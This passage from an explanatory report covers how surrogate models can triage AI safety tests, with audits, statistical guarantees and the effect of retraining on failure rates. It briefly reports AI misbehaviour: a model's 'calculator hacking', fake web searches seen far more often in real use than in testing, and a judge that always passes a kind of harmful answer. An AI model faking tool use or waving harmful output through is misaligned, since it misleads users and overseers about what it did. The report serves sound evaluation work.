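The miss rate Hasan could guarantee was much higher than the one the screen achieved. With about 55 toxins for setting the cut-off, Hasan could not target a miss rate below 1.77%, and a target of 0.1% would have needed 999 toxins. The held-out families also differed from the toxins used to set the cut-off. To allow for this, Hasan added the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event, which raised the guaranteed limit from 5% to between 24% and 49%, depending on the family. Those limits are approximate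 because Hasan estimated the distance from the scores.

A guarantee can fail more badly when the surrogate chooses the cases. Ma and Zhao used a conformal method to set a minimum value for each candidate design, so that at most 20% of designs should fall below their minimum. This worked about as intended on random candidates, but in the worst case 99% of the designs the surrogate selected fell below their minimum. Repairs cause a similar problem in triage, because the failures that remain afterwards mostly have low scores.

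### Can a surrogate reduce the executions that a guarantee needs?

Ma and Zhao also ask whether a surrogate can ever reduce the number of real evaluations needed for a certified result, meaning one with a statistical guarantee. Their basic rule is that predictions may be used to choose what to evaluate next, but only real evaluations count as evidence. Under this rule, a bad surrogate can waste evaluations without making the guarantee false. For triage, this means a skipped test must never count as a pass.

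The answer depends on the goal. A surrogate can help a great deal in finding some design that clears a quality bar. In a search for neural-network designs in the top 1%, screening 100 candidates at a time with a surrogate cut the number of evaluations per good design by a factor of 25. After accounting for training and auditing the surrogate, the factor was 14 for a search that produced 100 designs.

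If the goal is to certify the best item on a fixed list, a surrogate can't reduce the number of evaluations needed unless the items share some known structure. Without such structure, any unevaluated item could be the best, so every item needs its own evidence. In one case with noisy measurements, certifying that a choice from a list of 1,152 settings for a machine-learning model was close to the best took about 480,000 evaluations, while recommending a setting without a certificate took 340.

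Searching for failures resembles the first goal, and showing that no test on a list fails resembles the second. The theorem is about finding the best item, but the same reasoning applies to showing that a list has no failures, since any test that nobody has run could be the one that fails. Known structure can make it unnecessary to run every test, as with BEACON's proofs about source code. A third goal is to bound the failure rate, which random audits can do without running most of the list.

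### When trust in a surrogate expires

Ma and Zhao recommend auditing the candidates a surrogate selects rather than a random sample. In random audits, two of their linear surrogates each overrated about 25% of candidates. When each surrogate selected the candidates it rated highest from pools of 1,000, one never selected an overrated candidate and the other always did. A surrogate used for triage selects which tests to skip, so audits should run some of the tests it skipped.

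Ma and Zhao give a surrogate a "licence" if it passes such an audit. In their main example, they drew 120 pools of 100 neural-network designs, evaluated the design the surrogate ranked highest in each pool, and used the 12th-lowest result as a floor. With 95% confidence, no more than 20% of later top-ranked designs will fall below that floor. The limit held for all 12 licences they tested this way. But 20% is a loose limit for safety work, and by their formula a limit of 0.1% would require about 24,000 audits.

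A licence covers one trained surrogate and one source of candidates, and it expires when either changes. Ma and Zhao gradually added weak designs to the pools. The old licences still held when the added designs had shifted the distribution by 10%, measured by total variation distance, but some failed at 20%. In theory, a 3% shift was enough to make the guarantee worthless. A fresh audit of 120 evaluations restored the guarantee in all 48 cases.

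Fresh audits also worked in all 24 cases where the designs had to perform well on a different dataset. This was a mild change, because the designs ranked almost identically on the old and new datasets. The surrogate's overall correlation with the true results barely moved, so a tester watching that number would not have noticed the change.

### What survives when the model is retrained every few weeks?

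Licences and recall guarantees both depend on a given test keeping the same chance of failing, and retraining the system under test changes that chance. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and found that the rates of 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Rates often varied even more during a single release, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions. A guarantee can therefore go out of date without any retraining.

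Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a correction for when the mix of tests changes. If the tester knows how much more or less common each kind of test has become, they can weight the known failures to match. The practical version of this correction assumes that any given test is as likely to fail as before, so it can't account for a new version of the model. The tester could rerun the old failures and keep those that still fail, but that sample would miss any failures the new version introduced.

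Other assumptions still hold because the tester can enforce them by freezing the surrogate, keeping the list of tests fixed, drawing audits at random and not counting predictions as results. The verdicts are less certain to be right. Ma and Zhao's guarantee allows for random measurement errors, but not for a judge that always passes a particular kind of harmful answer.

An audit also measures failures only in the test environment. Williams and colleagues predicted that calculator hacking, the fake web searches first seen in GPT-5.1, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

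An audit covers only the version it tested, so its cost recurs with each release. At $2 a test, auditing 30,000 skipped tests costs $60,000, which is small next to the $1.8 million saved by skipping 900,000 tests. A developer who releases a new version every four weeks would need 13 such audits a year, costing $780,000. An audit that finds no failures puts an upper bound of about 90 on the failures missed in that version. A recall guarantee would cost more, since each version would need about 59,000 random executions to collect enough failures.

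Repeated audits gradually reveal failures that persist. If the tester puts the skipped tests in random order and audits the next 30,000 with each version, they will all have been run after 30 versions. A test that fails in every version has a 43% chance of being run within a year, but a failure that first appears in the latest version has only a 3% chance of being found in that version's audit.
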